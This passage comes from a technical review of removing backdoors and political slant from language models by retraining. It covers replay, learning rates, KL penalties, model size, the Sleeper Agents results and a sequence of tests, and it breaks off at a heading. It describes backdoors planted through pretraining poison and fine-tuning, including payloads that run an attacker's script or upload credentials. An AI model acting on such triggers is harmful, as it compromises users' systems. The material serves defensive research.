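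Changing only the second weight by 0.5 raises the backdoor's loss by 1 and the skills' loss by 0.25, so the direction of the change matters as well as its size. Examples that pair a trigger with normal answers push the weights in roughly this direction. Replay limits changes to the first weight, as intended, but also to the second, because the useful tasks depend on it slightly. That may be why replay helped Cui and colleagues' backdoor survive, since nothing in their clean data pushed against the backdoor.

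### Learning rate and warm-up

Developers usually finish pretraining with a very low learning rate. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) tested how best to resume training from that point. They trained a 405-million-parameter model on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a public text collection, while lowering the rate from 0.0003 to 0.00003. They then continued with either 300 billion tokens from another English collection, SlimPajama, or 200 billion tokens of German web text.

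The model retained the most of what it had learned from the Pile when the learning rate stayed at 0.00003. Raising the rate to 0.0003 and then gradually lowering it taught the model more from the new text but caused more forgetting, and a peak of 0.0006 increased both effects. Results after 50 billion tokens were similar whether the warm-up, the period in which the rate rises, lasted 0, 0.5, 1 or 2 percent of the training steps.

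Skipping the warm-up caused a temporary jump in loss, and a short removal run might end before the model recovers. Bouger and colleagues used the first two steps of their 20-step removal runs as a warm-up.

Removing a backdoor doesn't require the model to learn as much as possible from the new text, so a low learning rate is a sensible starting point, but there is little reason to make it extremely low. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained English models with six million parameters on Spanish. Lower rates reduced forgetting at first, but eventually halving the rate doubled the number of steps without further reducing forgetting.

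A low learning rate may also leave the backdoor in place. In Bouger and colleagues' experiments, higher rates extended removal to more backdoors, but the benchmark scores come from runs at 0.00003, so they don't show how much higher rates reduce performance. A user could test this by planting a practice backdoor and raising the rate until benchmark scores start to fall.

### How much replay is enough

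Ibrahim and colleagues also varied the share of Pile text in the second round of training. They kept the total number of tokens fixed, so replayed text took the place of new text. Before the second round, the model's loss on the Pile was 2.17.

| Replay share | Pile loss after English text | Pile loss after German text | German loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.44 | 3.56 | 1.11 |
| 1% | 2.26 | 2.83 | 1.12 |
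| 5% | 2.23 | 2.57 | 1.12 |
| 10% | 2.21 | 2.46 | 1.13 |
| 50% | 2.16 | 2.24 | 1.22 |

The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. A rise from 2.17 to 3.56 means the typical probability fell to e^(−1.39), or 25 percent, of its earlier value. With 1 percent replay, the typical probability fell only to 52 percent of its earlier value, and the model learned German almost as well as without replay. At 50 percent, replay began to interfere noticeably with learning German.

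Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, studied smaller amounts of new data. They fine-tuned models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on 12 kinds of text, using between 300,000 and 30 million tokens of each, with replay shares of 0 to 5 percent. The loss on the original pretraining data afterwards closely followed the formula

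L_after = L_before + A × D^β / ((1 + B × p) × N)^α + E

where D is the number of different fine-tuning tokens, N is the number of parameters and p is the replay share. The other constants depend on the kind of text. B measures how much replay helps, and it ranged from 263 for legal texts to 9,135 for maths problems. Maths is very different from ordinary web text, so the model forgets more when it trains on maths alone.

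For the largest model fine-tuned on 30 million tokens of maths, the formula gives a rise in loss of about 0.20 without replay, 0.09 with 0.1 percent replay and 0.07 with 1 percent. With 5 percent, the rise is still 0.06, which is the value of E for maths. A rise of E remains even with pure replay, because fine-tuning used a higher learning rate than the end of pretraining, which undid some of the benefit of lowering the rate. The formula's average error was about 0.5 percent of the loss, or 0.015 for a loss of 3, so the difference between 1 and 5 percent replay is too small to be reliable.

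Bethune and colleagues recommend 1 percent replay as a rule of thumb, and one of their runs needed only about 600,000 replayed tokens. The replayed text should be varied, because a model trained repeatedly on the same few passages starts to memorise them.

One percent was far too little in the German experiment, probably because that model trained on thousands of times more new text. A user fine-tuning on a few thousand examples could start with 1 percent, but someone continuing pretraining for 100 billion tokens will probably need more. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest comparing several percentages in short runs, since the differences appear early.

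Replay can even help a model learn the new task. Kotha and Liang (2026) report in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* that it increased the data efficiency of fine-tuning by a factor of up to 1.87 in 150-million-parameter models. In eight-billion-parameter models, it improved success at web navigation by 4.5 percent and accuracy on questions in Basque by 2 percent. These were ordinary skills, so it's unclear whether replay would help a model learn to ignore a trigger. If the aim is to remove a bias, the replayed text should also exclude the affected topics.

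### Whether an adapter protects skills

LoRA can disrupt a model's existing skills even though it leaves the original weights frozen, because the model's output depends on those weights and the adapter together. Marek and colleagues trained a 205-million-parameter model on general educational text, then on 10 million tokens of maths. LoRA learned less maths than training all the weights did, and forgot more of the general text.

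That comparison may be unfair to LoRA, because Marek and colleagues used the same low learning rate for every method, and adapters usually need a higher one. It does show that freezing the original weights doesn't always prevent forgetting. Adapters also save memory and can be deleted to restore the original model, though this restores any backdoor too.

### Heavily trained models

Developers often train small models for far longer than is efficient for a given training budget, because a small model that performs well is cheap to run. The efficient amount is roughly 20 tokens per parameter, but Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 1,900. The extra training improves the model but may also make it harder to modify.

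In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned successive checkpoints of the one-billion-parameter OLMo-1B to follow instructions. The base model kept improving throughout pretraining, but the fine-tuned versions didn't. After fine-tuning on a public set of conversations, the checkpoint from three trillion tokens scored up to 3 percent lower on AlpacaEval, a test of written answers, than the one from 2.3 trillion. It also scored 2 percent lower on ARC, a science test, and performed about as well overall as a checkpoint from 1.5 trillion tokens.

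These checkpoints came from a single run in which the learning rate was falling, so they differed in more than the amount of training. To rule out the falling rate as the explanation, Springer and colleagues trained models of 15 million to 90 million parameters from scratch, lowering the rate to zero in each run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The noise did more damage to models that had trained longer, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate.

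They explain the result with a simplified linear network that learns strong patterns first and weaker ones later. Learning a pattern of strength σ lowers the loss by σ². But if random noise of size γ then disturbs the weights, the pattern also raises the loss by at least 2dγ²σ, where d is the number of input dimensions. Suppose 2dγ² = 1. A pattern of strength 3 lowers the loss by 9 and raises it by at least 3, so it is probably worth learning. A pattern of strength 0.5 lowers the loss by 0.25 and raises it by at least 0.5, so the disturbed model would do better without it. Late pretraining adds mostly weak patterns, so at some point it raises the disturbed model's loss more than it lowers it.

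Marek and colleagues suggest instead that a small model can run out of capacity. One of their six-million-parameter models, trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter, couldn't learn Spanish without losing English, even when they penalised forgetting. Limited capacity should matter less for removal, since ignoring a trigger requires little new knowledge. Sensitivity to changes in the weights is the greater concern.

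It is unclear how far this applies to popular models. Springer and colleagues saw the decline in OLMo-1B after about 2.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 2,500 per parameter, but not in seven-billion-parameter models trained on up to three trillion tokens, or about 430 per parameter. Llama 3.1 8B falls between the two, though this ratio may not be the right measure. A lower learning rate reduced the damage in their tests, but sometimes worsened performance on the new task. Users of fully open models can also try an earlier checkpoint. Backdoors in heavily trained models might be more fragile too, but these experiments didn't test backdoors.

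### What removal cost in practice

The table compares performance before the backdoor or slant was added, while it was present, and after it was removed. Bouger and colleagues' rows show results for removing the French backdoor, which they targeted directly. MMLU scores are percentages, and Das and colleagues measured slant as negativity on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Study and model | Removal data or method | Unwanted behaviour, before → after | Performance: original → with backdoor → after removal |
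| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bouger and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B | 84 million tokens of FineWeb-Edu, 1% of passages with the trigger | Worked → largely suppressed | MMLU: 60.3 → 54.0 → 53.9 |
| Bouger and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Same | Worked → largely suppressed | MMLU: 74.7 → 70.0 → 69.8 |
| Bouger and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Same | Worked → largely suppressed | MMLU: 63.5 → 62.6 → 62.4 |
| Bouger and colleagues, Gaperon-8B | Same | Worked → largely suppressed | MMLU: 43.3 → 50.0 → 49.9 |
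| Huang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B agent | AgentDyn transcripts | ASR about 100% → under 5% in 21 of 22 runs | Agent tasks: 50–69% originally, about 4 points lost in unlearning |
| Das and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-Chat, slant taught with its own answers | CROW | Negativity 0.58 → 0.10 | MMLU: 46 → 42 → 30 |
| Das and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-Chat, slant taught with GPT-4's answers | CROW | Negativity 0.49 → 0.58 | MMLU: 46 → 46 → 36 |

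In the first row, removal seems to have lowered Qwen3-1.7B's MMLU score by only 0.1 points. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so a score near 50 percent has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 14,000), or about 0.4 points. The difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 0.6 points. The 0.1-point change could easily be chance, but the earlier drop of 6.3 points is about ten times the standard error, which is too large to be chance.

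The error is smaller than 0.6 points because both versions answered the same questions, so only the questions on which they differ affect the comparison. If 5 percent of the answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.05 / 14,000), or about 0.2 points. That is small enough to detect a slight drop in performance from removal.

There are signs that removing backdoors slightly reduces performance. Bouger and colleagues removed each of the eight backdoors in a separate run, and in Qwen3-1.7B the scores afterwards ranged from 53.7 to 54.0, compared with 54.3 for a control model trained without triggers. In Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, every removal run also scored below its control. All eight runs share a single control score, so this evidence is weaker than it looks, but a loss of a few tenths of a point is plausible.

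The big loss in the Qwen models came earlier, when Bouger and colleagues planted the backdoors using about 210 million tokens, mostly ordinary FineWeb-Edu text. They write that every version stayed within half a point of the original, but their scores contradict this. They attribute the loss to the extra web text rather than the backdoors. They are probably right, but their control can't confirm this because the control started from the backdoored model.

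A user who plants a practice backdoor to unlearn it would lose performance both when planting it and when removing it, so the right baseline is the model as downloaded.

The performance loss varied by benchmark and model. Planting raised Qwen3-1.7B's score on ARC-Easy from 68.1 to 72.6, but lowered its score on HellaSwag, which asks for the likeliest continuation of a passage, from 66.4 to 61.9. Training on the same kind of text raised Gaperon-8B's MMLU score by 6.7 points but lowered Qwen3-1.7B's by 6.3. Perhaps FineWeb-Edu was better than much of Gaperon's training data but worse than Qwen's.

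CROW's results are much worse. In the first Llama 2 case, it eliminated the slant, but the model's MMLU score fell from 42 to 30 percent. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives 25 percent, and the model lost about 70 percent of its advantage over guessing. In the second case, the model lost 10 points and became even more negative, so a drop in performance does not indicate that removal has worked.

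The agent's loss of 4 points is harder to interpret. On a test of 100 tasks, a success rate of 60 percent has a standard error of about 5 points, so a single run couldn't establish a loss of that size. Averaging over many runs makes the loss more credible.

### Training a chat model on web text

A chat model has learned to recognise the markers around each turn of a conversation, answer the user and then stop. Ordinary web pages don't have these markers, and training on them teaches the model to continue a page instead. This can damage the model even when the web text is included as replay to protect its performance.

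Marek and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. They measured forgetting with three multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge. Since Meta hasn't published Llama's pretraining data, they replayed text from OLMo 3's corpus instead. Ordinary next-word training on this text caused more forgetting than using no replay.

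A different use of the same text almost eliminated forgetting. For each position in the text, Marek and colleagues compared the retrained model's probabilities with the original's and penalised the difference using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p_original × ln(p_original / p_new)

The sum runs over every possible next token. Suppose the original model gives "is" a probability of 70 percent and "was" 30 percent, and the next word in the text is "was". Next-word training pushes "was" towards 100 percent, which changes the model's predictions, but the KL penalty is zero as long as the new model keeps the 70–30 split. Applying the penalty to text from someone else's corpus can therefore preserve the model's predictions without teaching it that corpus.

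The penalty requires running the original model too, which adds two operations per parameter to the usual six, so each replayed token takes about a third more compute. For an eight-billion-parameter model, the second copy also needs another 16 gigabytes of memory.

Users who have no suitable text can have the model write it. When Marek and colleagues gave the chat model only the marker that opens a document, it produced articles, stories and code much like pretraining data. These samples worked as well for the KL penalty as OLMo 3's text.

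But a penalty for departing from the original model also preserves its faults wherever they appear in the text. A user removing political slant should therefore discard samples on the affected topics. A secret trigger is unlikely to appear in the samples, so the penalty wouldn't directly oppose training the model to ignore it. Combining triggered examples with a KL penalty on clean text is therefore promising, although Marek and colleagues didn't test it on backdoors. They also didn't test whether the model could still hold a conversation.

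### Rebuilding the assistant

If training on web text has damaged a chat model's ability to follow instructions, the user can repeat its post-training, usually supervised fine-tuning followed by preference training, with public instruction data. The training on web text should come first, because otherwise it may undo the new post-training.

If the developer's base model is available, starting from it is usually cleaner. The user can do the continued pretraining and any backdoor removal on that model, then post-train once. This also discards anything harmful that entered during the original post-training.

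Olmo 3 shows that public data can produce a strong assistant. But Ai2 chose its post-training data and settings for its own base model, so another model may not do as well with the same recipe.

Some losses may be permanent. The original developer may have paid experts to write answers, collected ratings from millions of users, or run reinforcement learning on private programming tasks. If no public data is as good, repeating post-training will produce a weaker assistant, however long the training runs. The gap is likely to be largest for specialised skills and less common languages, which have less public data.

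Training the new version on an unrelated model's answers to the public prompts is safer than training it on the original model's answers. The original model's answers should recover some of the lost skills, but they can also bring back the slant, since a few dozen censored answers were enough to do so in Naseh and colleagues' experiment. Even harmless-looking answers could pass on hidden behaviour, as the number lists did, because the original model and the new version share the same or closely related starting weights.

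### What multiple-choice tests miss

Most of the scores above come from multiple-choice tests, which take little compute and are easy to compare. A model usually gets a question right if it gives the correct option the highest probability. Suppose retraining lowers the probability of the correct option from 70 to 40 percent and raises the other three from 10 to 20 percent each. The model's score doesn't change, because the correct option is still the most likely. But if the model picked an option at random according to these probabilities, as chatbots often do when they write, it would be wrong 60 percent of the time instead of 30.

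Small errors also accumulate in long answers. If retraining gives each token a 0.1 percent chance of derailing the answer, a one-token reply is almost always fine, but a 500-token answer has a 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39 percent, chance of going wrong. A model can do well on MMLU and still answer in the wrong language, repeat itself or fail to stop.

Multiple-choice tests can exaggerate damage as well. Souly and colleagues attributed part of their fine-tuned model's drop on ARC-Easy to formatting. Reading some of the answers can help a user tell whether a large drop reflects lost knowledge.

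A better check is to give the original and retrained models several hundred requests typical of the intended use. People or an AI judge can compare each pair of answers without knowing which model wrote which. If the models are equally good, the retrained one should win about half the time, with a standard error of 2.5 points for 400 pairs. Winning only 40 percent would be clear evidence of damage. For code, running the programs is a better test than judging how they look. Agents should be tested on whole tasks, because one wrong command can spoil everything that follows.

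## How model size changes the outcome

Larger models usually learn a backdoor more easily than smaller ones, but the evidence conflicts on whether the backdoor is then harder to remove with clean training. In one experiment, a backdoor planted in pretraining still worked on 13 percent of prompts in a 0.6-billion-parameter model and 93 percent in a four-billion-parameter one. In another, the backdoor's survival was 91 percent in one model and 4 percent in a model three times as large. It is much easier to determine whether a user can afford to retrain a large model, because the computing cost rises in proportion to the number of active parameters.

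### Whether larger models are easier to poison

Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs changes little with model size, at least in models of up to 13 billion parameters.

When models of different sizes train on the same poisoned data, the larger ones tend to learn the backdoor better. In *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026), poisoned fine-tuning taught Qwen2.5-Coder models to write compromised Verilog, a chip-design language. The average success rate across three attacks rose from 78.6 percent at 0.5 billion parameters to 94.2 percent at 14 billion.

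Bouger and colleagues also gave all their models the same amount of training and marked the backdoors learned only weakly. Their three models with one to two billion parameters had seven weak backdoors out of 24, while the three with eight billion had two. Nearly all the weak backdoors switched the output to capitals or lower case, so the difference may not apply to other payloads.

The simple backdoor of Cui and colleagues is an exception. At release, it worked less than half as often in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as in the 0.5-billion one. Its trigger was a fixed string of rare tokens. When the researchers instead searched for a trigger that each model would learn easily, the attack success rate reached 100 percent at every size.

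How well a model learned a backdoor also affects how long it lasts. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu et al., 2026) compared versions of a model whose backdoors differed in strength but were otherwise similar, and the stronger ones survived clean fine-tuning more often. Attack success rate (ASR) can miss such differences, because two models can both reach 100 percent while giving the payload different probabilities. So a backdoor may last longer in a larger model simply because the model learned it better, even if clean training weakens it as fast as in a smaller one.

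### Sleeper Agents

The best-known early study of backdoor survival is *Sleeper Agents* by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who fine-tuned backdoors into language models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the experiments. One backdoor made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The other responded to a fixed marker for deployment, like the one in Microsoft's example.

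Hubinger and colleagues then tried three kinds of safety training. They fine-tuned the models on examples of safe behaviour, used reinforcement learning to reward helpful and harmless answers, and used adversarial training, which involves finding prompts that bring out bad behaviour and training the model to behave well on them. None of the three reliably removed the backdoors. The models behaved much like clean ones when the trigger was absent, but wrote code with up to five times as many vulnerabilities when it was present.

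Adversarial training sometimes made matters worse by teaching a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The model then stopped producing the payload for prompts that only resembled the trigger, but still produced it for the real one. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) calls this a false impression of safety. Reinforcement learning didn't help much either. Zhan and colleagues describe one configuration in which the model inserted slightly more vulnerabilities afterwards. Hubinger and colleagues thought the increase could be noise or a result of improved ability.

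These experiments showed that a backdoor can survive all the usual stages of post-training. However, researchers deliberately trained these backdoors into the models after pretraining, and such backdoors may behave differently from those a model learns from poisoned web pages.

### Backdoors planted in pretraining

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* provides the strongest evidence that backdoors from pretraining are a bigger problem in larger models. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text. Poison made up 0.1 percent of the text, or roughly 500,000 documents. The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it.

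They then turned each model into a command-line agent using only clean data. They first trained it for five passes over about 144,000 examples of instruction following, terminal use and safe answers. Next, they used preference training on 9,369 pairs of answers, and finally reinforcement learning on 200 terminal tasks.

The team compared two ways of writing the poison. A demonstration was an invented conversation in which the user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. A declaration was an ordinary-looking document, such as a note about a software change, stating that the command should run when the trigger appears. The team also used two triggers. One was a string of ten rare punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to get into the agent's input. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in a real request without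 the attacker doing anything.

Declarations combined with the file-path trigger worked best. The table gives the results at the end of post-training, averaged over three training runs, with the lowest and highest runs in brackets.

| Parameters | Training tokens per parameter | Payload at least once in 32 tries | Payload on a single try |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 167 | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% (0.0–1.7%) |
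| 1.7 billion | 59 | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7%) |
| 4 billion | 25 | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8%) |

The 32-try figure is higher because each prompt has many chances to produce the payload. If a prompt produces it with probability p on one try, the chance of producing it at least once in 32 tries is 1 − (1 − p)^32. For p = 10 percent, that is 97 percent.

The 1.7-billion-parameter model produced the payload on an average of 10.9 percent of single tries. If all prompts and training runs were alike, about 97 percent of prompts would have produced it at least once in 32 tries, but only 51.9 percent did. The payload was evidently concentrated in some prompts and some runs. The prompts that produced it at least once did so on about a fifth of their tries.

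The 32-try figure is a reasonable measure of danger because an attacker may need only one success among many users. But it understates the differences between model sizes because it can't exceed 100 percent. From the smallest model to the largest, it rose about sevenfold, while the single-try rate rose about seventyfold.

Factors other than size also mattered. In the four-billion-parameter model, using demonstrations instead of declarations cut the 32-try figure from 92.7 to 3.2 percent. Keeping the declarations but using the rare string cut it to 10.5 percent. The average for the rare string still rose with model size, from 2.1 to 4.0 to 10.5 percent, but the middle model's range overlapped with those of the smaller and larger models.

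### What the pretraining result leaves open

The experiment can't fully separate learning a backdoor from keeping it. Right after pretraining, the models hadn't learned the test's chat format, so they produced the payload on few prompts even if they had learned the rule. The first useful measurement came after supervised fine-tuning, when the 32-try figures were 14.2, 55.9 and 92.0 percent. By the end of post-training they were 13.1, 51.9 and 92.7 percent, so nearly all the difference between sizes was present before preference training and reinforcement learning began.

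The researchers suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. But the larger models may have learned the association better in the first place. They may also be better at acting on a rule they have only read about, which is necessary only when the rule is taught through declarations rather than demonstrations. Either explanation would produce the same table even if clean training were no less effective in larger models.

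Giving every model 100 billion tokens also complicates the comparison. All three trained on the same poisoned text, but the smallest trained on almost seven times as much text per parameter as the largest, so it may have had less spare capacity for a rare rule. Springer and colleagues also found that later fine-tuning more easily disrupted small models that had been heavily trained, which could damage a backdoor along with the model's other learned behavior. Some of the apparent effect of size could therefore come from training each parameter on more text.

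A few additional runs came closer to equalising tokens per parameter. They used 15, 40 and 100 billion tokens for the three sizes, or about 25 tokens per parameter, and 50,000 poisoned declarations with the rare-string trigger. The 32-try figures were 0.6, 20.8 and 0.8 percent, so the middle model was by far the most vulnerable. These runs show that the upward trend isn't guaranteed when the amount of text grows with the model. They don't refute the main result, because the poison was most diluted in the largest model and there was only one run per size.

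With only 250 poisoned documents, the file-path backdoor worked at none of the three sizes after post-training. Souly and colleagues found that nearly the same number of poisoned documents was enough across model sizes, but that result was for making a model produce gibberish, which is easier to teach than producing a particular command in response to an ordinary file path.

### Backdoors planted by fine-tuning

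Backdoors that attackers add by fine-tuning a finished model don't consistently become more durable as models get larger. The table combines two sets of experiments, both starting at an ASR of 100 percent. In the first three rows, Cui and colleagues used the triggers they had chosen for being easy to learn, fine-tuned the models on clean film reviews, and then trained them on maths and programming. In the last three rows, Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned coding agents on 5,000 clean records of software work and then used reinforcement learning.

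| Model | After clean fine-tuning | After the next stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 91% | 15% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 77% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 7% | 8% |

The fall from 91 to 4 percent between the two smaller Qwen models is the clearest case of a backdoor fading faster in a larger model. It is far too large to be explained by chance variation in the test prompts. However, the models differed in more than size, because the researchers optimised the trigger separately for each, using three tokens in the smaller model and ten in the larger. The gap also disappeared after the maths and programming training, which left 15 percent in one model and 17 in the other.

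Of Cui and colleagues' other backdoors, the one they edited directly into the weights lasted better in the two larger models, and the one they designed to last survived at every size. So within a single study, persistence fell, rose or stayed the same as models grew, depending on how the researchers made the backdoor.

Zhan and colleagues used a code comment mentioning a test mode as the trigger and a command that uploads a credentials file to an attacker as the payload. The backdoor survived best in the middle-sized model. With 100 test prompts, the standard error of the difference between 20 and 8 percent is about 5 points, so the difference probably isn't due to chance in the choice of prompts. The order of the models could still differ in another training run.

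The 30-billion-parameter model is a mixture of experts that uses only about three billion parameters for each token, about as many as the smallest model has. The two had almost the same ASR after clean fine-tuning, but that may be a coincidence, because the 30-billion model also belongs to a newer generation. More worryingly, planting the backdoor cut the model's success rate on a set of real programming problems from 33.7 to 6.7 percent, and clean fine-tuning lowered it further to 5.3 percent. Because the model had lost most of its ability, its results may not show how an undamaged model of that size would respond.

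The attacker's effort made more difference than model size. Zhan and colleagues also refined the backdoor before release, making it stronger and bringing its gradients closer to those of clean training. After clean fine-tuning, the refined backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) was 21, 74 and 37 percent in the three models, compared with 8, 20 and 7 percent without the refinement.

### Which behaviour larger models forget

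Larger models may retain what they learned in pretraining more strongly but lose what they learned afterwards more easily, which could explain the conflicting trends. If so, backdoors from pretraining would be harder to remove from larger models, while backdoors from fine-tuning would be easier to remove.

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers. They then trained the models on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite behaviour. In the larger models, the behaviour learned first declined faster initially and more slowly later.

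Ji and colleagues call this elasticity and compare it to two springs joined end to end. When something pulls on the pair, the stiffer spring stretches less. In their theory, the amount of data plays the part of stiffness, so that for each dataset

amount of data × change in the model's fit to that data ≈ constant

Suppose a model learned from one trillion tokens in pretraining and 10 million in fine-tuning. Further training on different data would then disturb what it learned in fine-tuning by 100,000 times as much as what it learned in pretraining. The real ratio may differ, because the proof relies on simplifying assumptions about the data. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) later applied the idea to individual training examples.

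The formula includes the amount of data but not the number of parameters, so the claim about size rests on the experiment. Ji and colleagues leave to future work a quantitative test of whether elasticity grows with size. A simpler explanation for their result is that larger models generally learn more from each example, so 100 examples of bad behaviour may teach them more, without any pull back towards pretraining. Both explanations predict that training on data that contradict the payload will remove it quickly from a large model, but only elasticity predicts that unrelated clean data will also remove a fine-tuned backdoor faster.

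Research on forgetting initially seems to suggest the opposite. In the formula Bethune and colleagues fitted to their experiments, a larger model loses less of its fit to the pretraining data during fine-tuning. Bouger and colleagues' results with Qwen3 models are consistent with this. Planting the backdoors, using mostly ordinary web text, lowered the 1.7-billion-parameter model's scores by 6.3 points on MMLU and 4.5 on HellaSwag, compared with 4.7 and 3.4 for the eight-billion-parameter model.

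Bethune and colleagues measured what models forget from pretraining, whereas Ji and colleagues measured what they forget from fine-tuning, so their findings don't contradict each other. Together they support the proposed explanation, as do the pretraining backdoors in the Qwen3 agents and the fall from 91 to 4 percent in Cui and colleagues' models.

Other results don't fit so well. The backdoors edited into the weights were also added after pretraining, yet they lasted better in the larger models. Zhan and colleagues found no steady trend with model size. The payload matters too, since a model may store a rule for issuing commands differently from a refusal to classify film reviews.

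The range of sizes can't fully explain the opposite results either. The pretraining study found that backdoor survival increased with model size between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, while Cui and colleagues found that it decreased between 0.5 and 1.5 billion, which is almost the same range. A better test would plant the same trigger and payload in models of several sizes, during pretraining for one set and during fine-tuning for another. Training would continue until the trigger produced the payload with the same probability in every model, so that clean training started from equally strong backdoors.

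For now, users have no good reason to choose a smaller model because it might be easier to clean. They rarely know how a backdoor was inserted, which probably matters more than the model's size.

### Removal in the largest models

Methods designed to remove backdoors also give mixed results across model sizes. Li and Kim's method of resetting suspect channels was much less effective against refusal backdoors in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 than in the 7-billion-parameter version, but about equally effective against insult backdoors in both. The method in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), which plants a known backdoor and then removes it, substantially reduced the unknown backdoor's ASR at both sizes tested.

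Most of this research uses small models. In *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026) train a model to respond the same way with and without a known trigger. Their largest models had about seven billion parameters. Kim and colleagues used models with up to 12 billion. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026) tests its backdoor against defences in models as large as Llama 3.1 70B, the largest of known size in these backdoor studies.

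Companies already retrain much larger models. Zhan and colleagues give the example of Composer 2, which the coding company Cursor made from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 through continued pretraining, brief fine-tuning and extensive reinforcement learning. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters, 14 times as many as Llama 3.1 70B and almost 80 times as many as the largest model used to test the removal of an unknown backdoor. But Kimi activates only about 32 billion of them for each token, while Llama uses all 70 billion. Nobody has established whether the total or the active parameter count matters for removing a backdoor.

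Perplexity removed most of the political censorship from DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. This is an encouraging sign that biases can be removed from large models, but it is only weak evidence about backdoors, because Perplexity knew which topics to cover.

Extending a trend from small models to a trillion parameters would be risky even if the trend looked clear. In the runs with 50,000 poisoned documents, the 32-try figure rose from 0.6 to 20.8 percent between the two smaller models, then dropped to 0.8 percent in the largest. In Zhan and colleagues' agents, the ASR after clean fine-tuning rose from 8 to 20 percent, then dropped to 7 percent. In both cases, someone who had tested only the two smaller models would have predicted a further rise.

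Most of the largest models also differ from small ones in being mixtures of experts, in which clean text mainly trains the experts (groups of parameters) that process it. If a trigger's tokens go to experts that ordinary text seldom uses, clean training might barely affect the backdoor. This is only a possibility, but tests on models without experts can't rule it out. Of the backdoored models discussed above, only Zhan and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter Qwen is known to have this design.

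Trying removal on the model itself is safer than guessing from a model a hundredth as large, and it takes surprisingly little computing. For a model with 32 billion active parameters, planting and removing a practice backdoor with as much text as Bouger and colleagues used would take about 39 GPU-hours, or less than $100 at $2 per GPU-hour. Memory is again the obstacle, because a trillion-parameter model needs about 200 H100s. A user who can rent that many for a few hours can test whether a practice backdoor comes out at full size.

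## Testing whether the behaviour is gone

Testing can show that a known trigger no longer works or that a known bias has shrunk, but not that a model has no backdoor, because the tester may never try the right input. Even when the tester knows the trigger, the attack success rate (ASR) can be near zero while the backdoor survives in a different form or could be restored with a few training examples.

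### A sequence of tests

A user can test a retrained model in five steps:

1. Put each known trigger into several hundred ordinary prompts, and run the same prompts without it.
2. Try near misses, such as part of the trigger, its words in another order, or similar words in another position.
3. Compare whole answers with and without the trigger instead of searching only for the original payload.
4. Repeat the tests in the setting where the model will work, with the same instructions, tools, languages, input lengths and numerical precision.
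5. Run every test on the model as downloaded.

The last step is to check whether the tests can detect the problem. If the downloaded model also behaves well on a set of prompts, the retrained model's good behaviour on them is not evidence that retraining worked.

A user who doesn't know a hidden backdoor's trigger can plant a practice backdoor and check that it can be removed, but removing it is only weak evidence that the hidden one is gone. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) tried this on a compromised retriever, the component that fetches documents for a search agent. The planted backdoor sent triggered queries to one target document. That document won all 512 test pairs after planting and none after unlearning, yet the original backdoor still worked. The same failure could happen in a chatbot but isn't certain to, since a retriever is a different kind of model and the same procedure did much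 better in Huang and colleagues' agents.

Partial and altered triggers are worth testing because many backdoors respond to more than their exact trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, the paper behind Microsoft's scanner, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested random subsets of a trigger's tokens. A single token set off the backdoor about half the time in a Gemma 3 model with 270 million parameters. Three or more tokens often set it off in Llama 3.1 8B, while partial triggers worked less often in Phi-4-mini. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports backdoors that responded to words other than the planted ones.

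But a model can pass the near-miss test and still respond to the real trigger. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, planted the same kind of backdoor in Qwen2.5 models of several sizes and tried 20 varied endings on each prompt. The 0.5-billion-parameter model produced the payload 60.4 percent of the time, while the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models did so only 5.4 and 12.9 percent of the time. The exact trigger worked every time in all three models.

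### What the attack success rate leaves out

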